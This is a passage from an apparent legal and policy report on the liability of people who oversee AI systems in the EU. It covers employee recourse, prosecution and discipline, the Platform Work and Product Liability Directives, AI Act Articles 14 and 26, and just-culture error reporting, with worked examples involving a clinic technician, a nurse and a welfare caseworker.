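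Section 823(1) protects a person's body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not money as such. A loan reviewer who carelessly approves a wrong refusal is therefore much less exposed to a claim from the applicant than the technician is to one from the patient.

**France** protects employees better. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes employers liable for harm their employees cause in their work. In the *Costedoat* judgment of 2000, the country's highest civil court held that an employee who stays within the limits of the task her employer gave her is not personally liable to outsiders. The technician was doing what the clinic had told her to do, so the patient would have to claim from the clinic. An employee loses this protection if she commits an intentional criminal offence, even on her employer's orders, and courts have also withdrawn it for some serious unintentional offences.

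In **the Netherlands**, the patient can choose whether to claim against the clinic or the technician. Under Article 6:170 of the Civil Code, an employer is liable for an employee's fault if the job made that fault more likely and the employer had a say over the conduct. The technician is also liable under the general rule on wrongful acts, but between the two, the clinic normally has to bear the whole loss.

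Patients in Germany and the Netherlands have good reason to sue the clinic, which has more money and usually insurance. A claim against the employee personally becomes important when the clinic is insolvent or uninsured. A German employee can demand that her employer take over the part of the debt that she would not have to bear under the recourse rules described below, but this does not help her if the employer cannot pay.

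Courts treat a public employee like the caseworker differently. In Germany, Article 34 of the constitution shifts liability to the state if she breaches an official duty while exercising public authority. French administrative law likewise makes the public body pay for faults connected with the service, and holds the employee personally liable only for misconduct that can be separated from the service. A claimant who has lost a benefit will usually appeal against the decision first, because he wants the payment back.

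In all three countries, the technician is liable only if she was at fault. If a competent technician would not have noticed the bleeding either, she owes nothing. Civil law therefore treats people who could not have prevented the harm more leniently than the newspapers in Elish's examples did. However, this protection depends on the evidence, and a judge who already knows about the bleeding may find it obvious on the scan, just as investigators who know how an accident ended may overestimate what the operators could have seen.

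### Whether designation raises the standard of care

Fault depends on how much care the law expected. A clinic that complies with Article 26(2) will have named the technician as an overseer, trained her and recorded both. A patient's lawyer could use those records to argue that she had to meet a higher standard of care than a colleague who only uses the software.

The argument for holding the overseer to a higher standard is that courts usually measure a professional against a competent member of the same profession, and she had accepted a post whose purpose is to catch the software's mistakes. The clinic had taught her about automation bias, so she would struggle to claim that she didn't expect it. Her designation as overseer may also create a duty she didn't have before, because tort law often doesn't hold people liable for merely failing to prevent harm but is stricter with someone who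 has taken on the task of preventing it.

The argument against holding an overseer to a higher standard of care because she has been designated is that Article 26(2) of the AI Act places duties on the deployer. It requires the clinic to find a suitable person and support her, but doesn't define what she owes to patients. Designation doesn't make her better at reading scans or give her more time for each one. If it were enough to raise the standard, a clinic could increase its employees' exposure to personal liability by filling in a form, without changing their working conditions. On this view, designating an overseer without giving her time or authority is evidence against the clinic, because it promised a safeguard and did not provide it.

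Article 26(2) does not apply yet, so no court can have decided what follows from a designation under it. Designation probably settles what the technician's task was without changing the level of skill required of her. She can't argue that checking the software was somebody else's job, but a court should compare her with a competent technician who had the same training, screen and number of scans to check. She was negligent if she had 12 minutes and did not open the scan, but the comparison may well favour her if she had 40 seconds.

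An overseer can weaken her position by keeping quiet. In German law, a person can be at fault for taking on a task that she knows, or should know, she can't perform. If an overseer realises that 40 seconds are not enough, she should therefore tell her employer in writing. The message moves responsibility towards the managers who set the pace and gives the deployer a reason to act. Under Article 26(5), a deployer will have to suspend its use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk even when staff follow the instructions.

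### Recovering the money from the overseer

Once the clinic has paid the patient €50,000, it may want to recover some of the money from the technician. This is recourse, a claim by someone who has paid compensation against another person who shares responsibility. All three countries restrict an employer's recourse against an employee. The employer chooses how to organise the work, profits from it and can buy insurance, while a single slip by an employee can cause a loss far larger than her salary.

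German labour courts developed a scale that bases an employee's liability on her degree of fault. For the slightest negligence she pays nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between her and the employer, considering how risky the work was, how much she earned, whether the employer could have insured the risk and how she had behaved before. Gross negligence normally makes her liable for the full amount, but courts can reduce it if it is out of proportion to her pay. She pays everything if she intended the harm itself and not only the breach of a rule, so a technician who deliberately skips a check but trusts that no harm will follow has not acted intentionally. The employer has to prove her fault.

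French employers can recover money from an employee only for *faute lourde*, which courts define as fault committed with intent to harm the employer. Under Article 7:661 of the Dutch Civil Code, the employee pays only if she acted with intent or "conscious recklessness", though the circumstances can occasionally lead to a different result. Conscious recklessness requires that she actually knew her conduct was reckless, not just that she should have known.

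The result for the technician might look like this. The German figures for ordinary and gross negligence are illustrations, because no statute sets a percentage or a ceiling.

| Her fault | Germany | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip that could happen to anyone | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Ordinary negligence | €10,000 if the court sets her share at 20%, or nearly three months' pay | €0 | €0 |
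| Gross negligence | Up to €50,000, or more than 14 months' pay; €10,500 if the court reduces it to three months' pay | €0 | €0, unless she knew she was being reckless |
| Conscious recklessness | As for gross negligence, with less reason for a reduction | €0, unless she meant to harm the clinic | Up to €50,000 |
| Intention to harm the clinic | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

Rubber-stamping is hard to place in this table. A technician who approves scans all afternoon without opening them does so knowingly. A German court could call that gross negligence, and a Dutch court would ask whether she realised how dangerous it was. If she skipped the scans because the clinic's quota left no time to open them, the clinic contributed to the loss, and a court could reduce or reject its claim. In France the clinic would recover nothing from her, with or without the quota, because she did not intend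 to harm it.

The technician works for a private clinic, but the caseworker is a public employee. The German constitution lets the state recover compensation it has paid from a public employee only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so the caseworker would owe it nothing for ordinary negligence. Most Dutch civil servants have had ordinary employment contracts since 2020 and come under Article 7:661, as the technician does. Whether an employer can also pass on a regulatory fine is a separate question, and the answer is disputed.

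These limits probably don't reduce careful checking by much. In the earlier model of the caseworker's choice, she lost €2,000 whenever the office traced a missed error to her. That is 20% of the €10,000 of harm, the same share as in the German example, and it was too little to make reading the file worthwhile for her. If a court made her pay the full €10,000, her gain from reading would rise to €7.00 per claim, more than the €5.50 it costs her, but a court could do this only if she had been grossly negligent or worse. Recourse is therefore a weak way to motivate overseers, and the few who face it can lose a lot of money.

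### Prosecution, discipline and loss of a licence

The rules that move civil liability from an employee to the organisation don't apply to criminal or professional disciplinary proceedings. Damages are meant to repair a loss, which they do even if the employer pays them on the employee's behalf. Nobody else can serve a prison sentence for her or be struck off a register in her place, because a criminal court judges what she did and a professional body judges whether she is fit to practise.

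The risk of prosecution depends mainly on the type of harm. Causing death or physical injury by negligence can be an offence in Germany, France and the Netherlands, so the technician could face a criminal investigation. Carelessly stopping someone's benefit is ordinarily not a crime, so the caseworker is at much less risk unless she acts dishonestly.

French law sets a higher threshold for people who caused harm only indirectly, including those who failed to take measures that would have prevented it. They are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a risk they could not have been unaware of. This could protect an overseer who missed a machine's error once, but it is less likely to protect one who had stopped checking.

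French and Dutch courts can convict both a company and an employee for the same event, so prosecuting the organisation does not necessarily protect the individual. German criminal law applies only to natural persons, although regulators can fine a company when its managers commit offences. A criminal investigation in Germany therefore has to look for a person who was at fault, and the person whose name is on the confirmation is the easiest to find. The Tempe crash is an American example of how such a case can end, with prosecutors clearing Uber of criminal charges and the safety driver pleading guilty.

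Discipline is the more likely danger for most overseers. An employer that can't recover any money from the technician may still warn her, withhold a promotion or, within the limits of dismissal law, end her contract. Three months without work would cost her €10,500 in pay, as much as the reduced German award for gross negligence. She could lose that pay even in France, where the clinic has practically no claim against her. The civil rules therefore protect her savings, but she still has much of the same reason to fear making a mistake.

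Doctors, nurses, lawyers and members of other regulated professions also answer to a professional body or licensing authority, which can restrict or withdraw their right to practise. It can act even if no one was harmed, and it generally expects professionals to use their own judgment whatever the software recommends. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system without examining the patient would struggle to defend herself by saying that the hospital had bought the system. She might have a better defence if the hospital had given her no way to disagree with it.

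### Legal protection for overseers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the only EU law considered here that expressly protects overseers from their employer. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Article 10(2) requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers and evaluate the effects of those decisions. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override a decision, and must be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions".

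The first half of that rule closely resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act, but the Act has no equivalent to the rule's protection for overseers. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends closing a courier's account because he seems to be faking deliveries. The overseer rejects the recommendation because she sees that his customers live in a block with a broken entrance door. If her manager cuts her bonus for overriding the software too often, she could argue that this is adverse treatment for doing her job. A lender's reviewer who overrides a recommendation to refuse a loan, for an equally good reason, has no such argument under the AI Act.

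The protection covers confirming a decision as well as overriding one, since both are part of the function. Its scope is uncertain. On a broad reading, it would cover anything an overseer does in her role, so a company could not discipline even someone who had approved every recommendation unread. A narrower reading would protect only a real exercise of the function, which excludes approving cases without looking at them. The narrower reading better fits the rule's purpose, which is to make oversight effective. It would still have to protect overseers who make honest mistakes, or they would be afraid to override.

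Article 10(5) adds that a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so every such decision can be traced to a person. But if the decision violates the worker's rights, Article 11 requires the platform to correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, to offer adequate compensation. The worker can also ask for a review and discuss the decision with a contact person, who needs the same competence, training and authority as an overseer. Article 11 does not expressly protect the contact person from dismissal, so a contact person who is not also an overseer might be unprotected.

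The directive binds companies only through national law, which each member state had to pass by 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would be late. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on figures from EUobserver, added Lithuania to the list after the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

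None of the three countries compared above was among the four. The count also doesn't show whether those four have copied the protection for overseers, which is one sentence in a long directive that most people associate with the employment status of couriers. The European Commission urged governments on deadline day to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay with the whistleblower directive.

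A fine against a government does not help an overseer whose employer has dismissed her. Under settled EU case law, she cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. She could ask the court to interpret existing dismissal law in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim compensation from the state if its delay caused her loss. Both routes are slower and less certain than relying on a national rule that forbids the dismissal.

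Outside platform work, Article 2(11) of the AI Act leaves room for similar protection. It allows the EU and member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and it allows collective agreements to do the same. A government could therefore extend the rule on overriding to hospitals and banks. A trade union could negotiate a maximum number of cases per day, a ban on override targets, or a promise by the employer to seek recourse only for intentional harm. That promise would help employees most in Germany, where ordinary negligence can otherwise cost them several months' pay. But Article 2(11) only permits such rules, so an overseer has no such protection until a rule or agreement is in place.

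Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements of the Act. It could help a caseworker who reports that her office assigns oversight to untrained staff, once the office has a legal duty not to do that. The protection wouldn't normally cover her overrides, because rejecting a flag is not reporting an infringement. If her manager dislikes her overrides, she would have to rely on ordinary employment law and any terms on overrides in her contract or a collective agreement.

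## How an overseer's mistake affects the manufacturer's liability

A patient's claim against a clinic or its technician generally depends on somebody's carelessness, but a claim against the company that made the software does not. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

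Software counts as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that develops a system for its own use can be a manufacturer too. Free and open-source software falls outside the Directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Only businesses such as manufacturers, importers and distributors are liable under the Directive, so any claim against the overseer depends on the national rules in the previous section.

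### When and where the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", but a correction published in May made the start date one day earlier (AboutPharma, *Responsabilità da prodotto difettoso e dispositivi medici*, 2026). Whether the Directive applies depends on when the product was placed on the market or put into service, not on when the injury happened. For medical devices, this date is set separately for each unit, so two infusion pumps of the same model on the same ward can fall under different laws. An update that substantially modifies a system effectively creates a new product, which may bring older software under the new rules.

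Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by late summer. Germany published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and Italy published its decree on 21 November, according to Innovation Post's *Prodotti difettosi, ecco come cambiano le regole sulla responsabilità dei fabbricanti* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, counts only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act.

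Other countries are behind. Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress in France or Spain. The Dutch bill was before parliament in the summer. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament. As with the Platform Work Directive, an injured person in a country that has missed the deadline cannot enforce the new Product Liability Directive against a private company. They have to use the older law, which is based on a 1985 directive and leaves it unclear whether software is a product.

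### Which harm counts

Under the Directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health; damage to property that its owner doesn't use exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses professionally. The manufacturer must also pay for financial losses that result from such damage. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

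Financial loss alone is not enough, nor is discrimination or a breach of privacy. Most of the decisions in the earlier sections therefore fall outside the Directive, however bad the software was:

| What happened | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient, who can't work for three months | Yes, including his lost wages |
| Faulty hospital software injures an employee who uses it | Yes |
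| A lender wrongly refuses a loan | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Hiring software rejects a woman because of her sex | No, discrimination alone doesn't count |
| A welfare office wrongly stops a payment | No, the loss is purely financial |
| A wrongly stopped payment leads to a depression that needs treatment | Possibly, but only for the illness and its consequences |
| A hospital loses income while it repairs a faulty system | No, the hospital is not a natural person |

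The depression case would be hard to win. The claimant would have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might doubt that anyone expects benefit software to protect mental health. Even if he succeeded, the compensation would not cover the missing payments, because they caused the illness and did not result from it.

People who lose a loan, a job or a benefit may still have claims under data protection law, discrimination law or national tort law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive meant to make fault-based claims over AI easier (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

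### Whether a product is defective if a human must catch its errors

Suppose a hospital uses a system that calculates drug doses. A nurse approves each dose on a screen, and an infusion pump then delivers it. The system proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 times. The manufacturer assumed that nurses would catch 95% of these, so that one dose in 200,000 would harm or endanger a patient. In practice they catch 60%, and the figure is one in 25,000. The software is exactly as accurate as the manufacturer claimed, but the risk to patients is eight times higher because the manufacturer was wrong about the nurses. (All these figures are invented.)

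Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective and depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what one patient or the manufacturer expected. One wrong dose doesn't prove a defect, because a court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, how people can be expected to use it, and the needs of its intended users. Expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

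The manufacturer's best argument is that the nurse's check is part of the product's safe use. It sold a tool that proposes doses to trained professionals, and it states in the instructions and on the screen that a nurse must check each one. A scalpel isn't defective just because it is dangerous in careless hands. Judging the software without the nurse's check would mean judging a product the manufacturer didn't sell. Article 14 of the AI Act partly supports this argument, since it allows a provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out.

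This argument has some force, because a court must take the intended use and users into account. If courts rejected it entirely, every AI system that can make a serious mistake would be defective, including those that make care safer. But the argument depends on the nurse checking carefully every time, and the manufacturer knows, or could easily find out, that real nurses don't.

Two of the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, support the reply that designers have to account for predictable inattention. Recital 31 extends foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives the example of a machinery operator who loses concentration. Recital 46 adds use that could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour. A nurse who has approved thousands of correct doses and clicks through a wrong one is behaving predictably,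 much like the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Under Recital 31, a warning or other information cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so displaying "always verify the dose" on the screen is not enough to defeat the claim. Skitka's result with the word "Verify" suggests that this strict rule is sensible. Instructions still matter because they are part of how the manufacturer presents the product.

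The recital's example concerns machinery, so applying it to someone who approves a computer's output is an inference. The Directive is too new for any court to have decided the point. The phrase "not unreasonable" also leaves room for disagreement. It clearly covers a tired nurse who misses one wrong dose, but it is much harder to apply to a nurse who tapes down the "approve" key and leaves the ward, even if somebody could have predicted that a few people would do this.

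The answer may depend on whether the manufacturer gave the nurse a check that an ordinary person could carry out on an ordinary shift. Suppose one version of the screen shows only the proposed dose and a large green button, while another shows the patient's weight, the previous dose and the usual range, and blocks anything above five times the usual dose until a pharmacist releases it. If both versions propose a tenfold overdose, a nurse using the first has little chance of noticing, but the second stops the pump even if she isn't looking. The manufacturer's argument is weak for the first version and much better for the second, because the second design does not rely on her attention alone.

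The patient can't win just by showing that the manufacturer later introduced the better screen, because under Article 7(3) a better product or an update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Under this rule, Uber's statement that its revised software would have braked earlier in the Tempe crash would not have been enough. The patient could still use the second screen to argue that a safer design was possible, as long as he also had other evidence.

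Ordinary understaffing is easy to foresee, so a manufacturer should expect nurses to be busy. It has less reason to foresee that a hospital will disregard the manufacturer's instructions and switch off the block on large doses. A change like that could even make the hospital a manufacturer, if it amounts to a substantial modification and the hospital then puts the altered system into use.

Software that keeps learning in use may learn the nurses' mistakes if it treats each approval as confirmation that the dose was right. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so it could not blame the nurses for teaching the system badly.

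Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, although some countries restrict it and Finland intends to continue excluding it. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company knew. It would be a poor defence against a claim about inattentive users, because psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s.

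### When a breach of Article 14 creates a presumption of defect

Normally the patient has to prove the defect himself. Under Article 10(2)(b), however, a court must presume it if he shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage he suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act probably qualifies where someone is physically injured, because its purpose includes preventing risks to health and safety and it sets requirements for the system's design. The patient would have to show that:

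- the dosing system is a high-risk AI system, and Article 14 already applies to it;
- the system itself falls short of Article 14, for example because the nurse has no effective way to reject a dose;
- the requirement that the manufacturer broke protects against the kind of injury he suffered.

The second condition separates the manufacturer's failures from the hospital's. If the hospital assigns untrained nurses to check doses, it breaches Article 26(2), but this does not make the product non-compliant. The distinction is less clear when the manufacturer leaves a safeguard to the hospital. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions require a second nurse to calculate every dose by hand, which no normal ward has the staff to do. The manufacturer has identified an oversight measure, as Article 14 allows, but a court could still find that the system did not permit effective oversight in use.

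The presumption covers only the defect. A court will also presume that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage typically results from such a defect. An overdose typically results from a screen that hides the patient's weight, but not from a missing stop button if the pump had already delivered the whole dose before anyone knew of the problem. The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, perhaps with tests showing that nurses working at normal speed reliably caught such errors.

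Compliance with Article 14 is not a complete defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if the product is defective because it obeyed the law, but Article 14 leaves manufacturers so much freedom over design that this exception will rarely apply. A system could meet every requirement in Article 14 and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

### What the delay to 2027 and 2028 does

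The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 without postponing the Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer can't break a duty that doesn't yet apply, so for a time patients will be able to sue under the new rules but not use Article 14 to obtain the presumption. If nobody changes the design significantly later, the position of a dosing system that is a high-risk medical device should be:

| When the system reaches the market | Product liability rules | Presumption from a breach of Article 14 |
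|---|---|---|
| Before 9 December 2026 | The old ones | No |
| 9 December 2026 to 1 August 2028 | The new ones | No |
| From 2 August 2028 | The new ones | Yes |

The gap lasts almost 20 months for medical devices and just under a year, until 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III. Many of those uses cause no damage that the Directive covers, but some can, such as software that ranks emergency calls.

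The gap's effects outlast it because the AI Act exempts systems already in service. If a hospital installs the dosing system in June 2028, uses it unchanged and injures a patient with it in 2035, the patient still could not base the presumption on Article 14.

He could argue that Article 14 shows what the public was entitled to expect even before it became binding, since the EU adopted it in 2024. The manufacturer would answer that legislators decided to give companies more time to comply. A court might reasonably treat the article as some evidence of good design, but the patient would still have the burden of proof.

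The delay may matter less for medical devices than it appears from the table, because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already applies. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use as far as possible, taking account of users' training and working environment. If the green-button screen breaches that duty, the patient can obtain the presumption without the AI Act. Software that isn't a medical device often has no comparable rule.

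Other rules make it easier for patients to prove a defect. Once a patient has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests with nurses. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, particularly because the technology is complex. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold, which may conflict with the Directive's aim of uniform rules.

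Germany has gone further on disclosure by also letting courts order third parties to hand over evidence, according to A&O Shearman. A hospital that the patient hasn't sued might therefore have to produce records of how quickly nurses approved doses and how often they rejected one. Those records could help either side, because they might show that every nurse missed errors of this type or that only one did. If the hospital refuses, the court can use coercive measures against it, but the refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

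### Whether a careless overseer reduces what the manufacturer owes

Suppose now that the dosing system misreads a decimal point and proposes 50 milligrams instead of 5. It shows only the dose and the green button. The nurse would have noticed the mistake if she had looked at the patient's chart, but she approves the dose without doing so, and the patient suffers €200,000 of harm. A court finds the product defective and accepts that both the defect and the nurse's carelessness caused the injury. It considers the manufacturer 60% responsible and the hospital 40% responsible because of its nurse's mistake.

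The manufacturer still owes the patient the full €200,000. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also caused the damage, and the nurse and the hospital are both third parties. The European Union gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. Since the manufacturer must pay in full even when someone else caused harm deliberately, it would be odd if a nurse's lapse reduced the amount.

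A different rule applies to the injured person's own fault. Suppose a man treats himself at home with a similar system, approves a wrong dose without looking at it, and also suffers €200,000 of harm. If the court puts his share of the fault at 30% and reduces his claim accordingly, he receives:

€200,000 × (1 − 0.30) = €140,000

The injured person bears the remaining €60,000. Article 13(2) allows a court to make such a reduction but does not require it, and the court could also reject the claim entirely. The same rule covers the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible. A self-employed dentist who is injured because his assistant approved a dangerous setting might therefore receive less. A nurse's mistake would not reduce a hospital patient's compensation under this rule, because the patient is not responsible for the nurse.

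The home user's lawyer will say that people predictably stop reading screens, which helps to show that the design was defective. The manufacturer will argue that the user was at fault because he stopped reading. Both can be right, since a designer may have to plan for carelessness even when the user is at fault for it. But if almost every user would have missed the error, a court has little reason to find this one negligent.

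| Situation | What the manufacturer owes the injured person |
|---|---|
| Defective system, careless nurse | €200,000 |
| Defective system, nurse who could not have noticed the error | €200,000 |
| Defective system, home user who is 30% at fault | €140,000, if the court reduces the claim in proportion |
| Safe system proposes the right dose, nurse enters it for the wrong patient | €0 |

In the last case the patient has to claim from the hospital. A nurse's mistake therefore cannot reduce the damages the manufacturer owes, but the manufacturer may still avoid liability entirely if it persuades the court that the mistake was the only cause or that the product was not defective. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to describe an accident as human error, much as Elish observed after aircraft crashes.

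### Who bears the cost in the end

After paying the patient, the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from other businesses liable for the same damage. Article 14 of the Product Liability Directive (unrelated to Article 14 of the AI Act) allows this, in accordance with national law. The pump maker could claim from the company that supplied the faulty dosing software, unless that supplier was a small enterprise and the pump maker had waived this right by contract.

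A hospital that only uses the system is normally not one of these businesses. National law decides whether the manufacturer can reclaim the hospital's 40%, or €80,000. If it can, the manufacturer ends up paying €120,000, unless the hospital is insolvent, in which case the manufacturer bears the full €200,000. Either way, the patient is paid without having to wait for the manufacturer and the hospital to settle their dispute about the nurse.

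Under Article 15, a manufacturer cannot use a contract clause such as "the clinician is solely responsible for every dose" to avoid liability to the patient. But the article protects only the injured person, so a manufacturer and a hospital may be able to agree that the hospital will reimburse whatever the manufacturer has to pay. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnity and recourse clauses before the new rules begin to apply. Hospitals should review these clauses just as carefully, because they may be agreeing to pay for defects that their nurses have no realistic chance of catching.

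These agreements also affect how safe the manufacturer makes the product. Suppose hospitals use the system for a million doses a year. The system proposes 100 dangerous doses, nurses miss 40 of them, and four patients each suffer €200,000 of harm, or €800,000 in total. A block on large doses would prevent 90% of that harm, or €720,000, and cost the manufacturer €500,000 a year. If the manufacturer bears all the damages, the block saves it €720,000 and is worth adding. If it can recover 40% of the damages from the hospitals, the block saves it only €432,000, which is less than the block costs. If the hospitals have agreed to refund all the damages, the block saves the manufacturer nothing, although it would still prevent €720,000 of harm to patients.

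## Setting up error reporting that does not punish the reporter

A manufacturer will add a block on large doses only if it learns that nurses are approving dangerous ones. The nurse who approved the dose is often the first to know, and she will think about what might happen to her before she tells anyone.

### Why punishment reduces reporting

Suppose the caseworker realises a week later that she confirmed a wrong flag. Using the earlier numbers, keeping quiet costs her €100 on average (a 5% chance of losing €2,000). If the office punishes mistakes she reports the same way as mistakes it discovers, reporting costs her the full €2,000.

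Suppose an overseer who keeps quiet about a mistake has a 5% chance of being caught and penalised €2,000, an expected loss of €100. If she would also give up €300 to put the mistake right, keeping quiet costs her €400 in all, and she will report the mistake as long as the penalty for reporting is below €400. Harsher punishment for every mistake, reported or not, gives her more reason to keep quiet. If her office doubles the penalty to €4,000, keeping quiet costs her €500 and reporting costs her €4,000.

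Forgiving reported mistakes does little to weaken a caseworker's reason to read the files. If she only glances at the screen, she doesn't know which of her confirmations were wrong, so she has nothing to report. The exception is when a claimant complains and she reports the mistake before her team leader hears of it. Schemes that waive penalties therefore usually have conditions about when the mistake was reported or how it was discovered.

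*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* surveyed nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and found that between 50% and 60% agreed with not reporting a medication error to avoid blame, punishment or a lawsuit. The survey recorded attitudes, so it doesn't show how many errors the nurses left unreported.

### Just culture in EU aviation law

Just culture is a rule that people can report honest errors without being punished, but still face sanctions for gross negligence and intentional harm. The British psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s. He argued that people report mistakes only where they trust their organisation, and that they also need to know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker later focused on who draws that line.

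The European Union has written this idea into aviation law. *Protection of the source of information (2008)*, an article of an earlier EU regulation, required member states not to bring proceedings over unintentional infringements they knew about only from a report, except in cases of gross negligence. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) now sets out fuller rules. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report significant safety events within 72 hours, and can report anything else they consider a hazard.

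The regulation defines just culture as one that does not punish people for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". It protects the person who reports and anyone the report mentions:

- The employer may not treat them worse because of what the report contains.
- Nobody may use the report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
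- The state may not bring proceedings over an unintentional infringement that it knows about only from the report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.

These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary lapse of attention falls well short of that threshold. The regulation does not stop injured people from suing, although member states may extend the protections to civil and criminal proceedings.

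### The American waiver of penalties

The United States has run its Aviation Safety Reporting System since the 1970s. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, it followed a 1974 airline crash after which investigators found that the parties involved in air traffic had not been sharing information. Pilots report to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does have that power, waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot has filed a report. NASA lists four conditions:

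- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not reveal an event covered by Section 609 of the Federal Aviation Act, which concerns a pilot's fitness to hold a licence;
- the authorities have not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years;
- the pilot submitted the report within ten days.

AOPA explains that the ten days start from the violation or from when the pilot knew, or should have known, about it. The waiver removes only the penalty, and the law firm Shackelford points out that the FAA can still record the violation.

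The people who read the reports may not work for the FAA or an airline. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the policy, NASA normally removed names within 72 hours. But the scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names still on them. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway is therefore protected, but not if the same mistake ends in a collision with another aircraft. The European rules don't exclude accidents.

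### Sorting errors, habits and recklessness

An organisation that promises not to punish honest errors needs a way to recognise them. Hospitals and airlines commonly distinguish between an honest error, a risky habit and recklessness. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2011) described a just culture as one in which the response depends on the quality of a person's choice and not on how serious the outcome was. David Marx, who founded a company that sells just culture training, gives the same advice in an article carried by The ICE Community. The procedure can run like this:

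1. Establish what the person did and what she knew at the time, if possible before telling the reviewers how the case ended.
2. Ask whether she meant to do what she did. If she misread a date or pressed the wrong button, it was an honest error. The organisation should support her and look at what made the slip easy.
3. If she made a choice, ask whether she saw the danger. Someone with a risky habit takes a shortcut that no longer seems dangerous to her, or that seems justified. She needs coaching, and the organisation needs to remove the reason for the shortcut. Someone who knows that the risk is serious and takes it without a good reason is reckless, and discipline is appropriate.
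4. Ask whether a comparable colleague, with the same training, workload and information, would have done the same. If so, punishing one person will not prevent the next mistake, and the organisation has to change the conditions.

Suppose the caseworker confirms 200 flags in one shift, and the last of them is wrong. The file contains a lease showing that the second adult has moved out. She had about two minutes per flag, far less than a careful check takes. Whether she deserves any blame depends on facts that the number 200 doesn't reveal:

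| What happened | Result of the sorting | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| She opened the file but misread the date on the lease | Honest error | Make the date easier to see |
| The office required 200 decisions, and she and her colleagues had stopped opening files | Risky habit that her colleagues share | Cut the quota, talk to the whole team, and ask the manager to explain the number |
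| The quota was 35, but she confirmed 200 to finish the week early, while her colleagues read their files | Risky habit, or recklessness if she knew how often flags were wrong | Coach her, or discipline her if she knew the danger |
| She had read a warning that morning that the address data were faulty, and confirmed the address flags anyway | Recklessness | Discipline her |

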